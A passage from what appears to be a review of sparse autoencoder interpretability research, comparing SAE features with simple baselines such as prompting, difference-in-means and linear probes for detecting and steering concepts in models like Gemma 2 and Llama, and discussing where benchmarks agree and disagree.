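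The researchers suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the target author from the others. To test this, they measured how many features the two sets of questions share, as a fraction of all features active on either. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, this overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.80 in GPT-2 Large and stayed at 0.96 in GPT-2 Small, as the explanation predicts. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell much further, from 0.94 to 0.33. But among the features most relevant to the intervention, Llama's overlap and selectivity both rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 features, so better separation can't be the whole explanation.

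Part of the benefit may come from the procedure. Weakening 500 features affects about 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest, so the same setting is much less targeted in a small dictionary. Selectivity is also a ratio, so it can be high even when very little changes. If the loss rises by 0.006 on the target author and 0.001 on the others, selectivity is about 6, even though the model performs almost as well on the target author as before.

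With those reservations, specific features seem to suit this task, at least in the larger models. The task targets a single author, and changing a broad feature for writers would affect other writers too. By contrast, the spelling edits by Chanin and colleagues, which had to control a letter wherever it was represented, worked better in the smaller dictionaries. The useful level depends on how broad the intended change is, which is a reason to want a dictionary with several levels. But neither study tested whether one hierarchical dictionary could work for both tasks.

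### Comparison with simple methods

Most of the tests so far compare SAEs with each other. A user also needs to know whether an SAE does better than a method that takes a few minutes to set up.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote examples with and without it. A method then had to detect the concept in new text or steer Gemma 2 into including it in its answers. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

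The simplest method, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
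| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

(LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.)

Much of the SAE's deficit in detection came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the labelled examples instead of the published labels, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still below difference in means, which used the same examples, and about equal to counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues say the automated labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so the benchmark probably tests specific features more than broad ones.

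Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got a tag only if it fired on most posts with the tag and on few others. Like matching features to a taxonomy, this favours tags that are neither too broad nor too narrow for the feature. With these labels, steering on several of the sites came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, though it stayed below prompting.

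The two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random. Jørgensen and Hansen filtered for features that strongly affect the model's output, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen's results therefore show that some SAE features steer well and that people can use good labels to find them. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept still can't assume that the dictionary has such a feature for it.

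In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. Absorption could have contributed, since harmful intent is a broad concept and a broad feature that fails to fire on some examples would make a poor detector, but the comparison doesn't show that absorption was the cause.

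*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary ones on many datasets. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but worse on average, and adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers gave no consistent gain. SAEs at first seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods could also do this. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about this work, the researchers add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is, which agrees with the results on artificial data.

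Matryoshka SAEs tend to be best or nearly best on the practical tasks in SAEBench, as Martin-Linares and Ling note, but they are compared there with other SAEs. The clearest comparison with a simple method comes from SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for the 4,096 most common true features. The probes got an average F1 of 0.974, against 0.88 for the best Matryoshka SAEs. The comparison isn't exact, since the SAE's features don't all correspond to those 4,096. But the probes show that the information was there in linear form, and the best hierarchical design still missed some of it.

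Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They had not been looking for it, so they could not have found it with a probe. The negative results concern concepts that the researchers already had in mind.

### Where the tests agree and where they clash

The results are most consistent across tests for matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs). They reconstruct activations best, but their features did badly in the image graphs, on SynthSAEBench and in sparse probing.

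The tests gave conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs with nested sizes, which did best on artificial data and on several language-model tasks but produced a small and mostly abstract graph on images. Two differences between the tests could explain this. First, SynthSAEBench and SAEBench score individual features, while the graph depends on pairs of features, so a dictionary can have accurate features but few pairs that pass the 0.9 threshold. Second, the innermost dictionary had only 96 features in the image experiment, compared with 2,048 in the Gemma experiment by Bussmann and colleagues. Sparsity also differed, with 64 features active per image overall and an L0 as low as 20 in the Gemma experiment. The 96-feature dictionary has to represent every image with very few features, and dictionaries that small mix concepts. Repeating the image test with a larger innermost dictionary would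 show how much of the failure is due to its size.

Detection and steering results don't always agree either. In *AxBench*, the features that detected a concept best were slightly worse for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found, to their surprise, that features chosen only for how well they detect a tag did steer towards it. Both studies used the same family of SAEs, so the difference may come from which features they kept.

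Co-activation tests have the weakest connection to practical use. A gate or threshold can raise a graph's implication score, and near-copies can raise its correlation score, without helping anyone detect or change a concept. A more direct test would use labelled examples of a parent concept, such as tennis, and each of its children. It would measure whether the parent feature detects tennis as well as a probe does, including in the cases its children cover, and whether changing one child feature does not affect its siblings.
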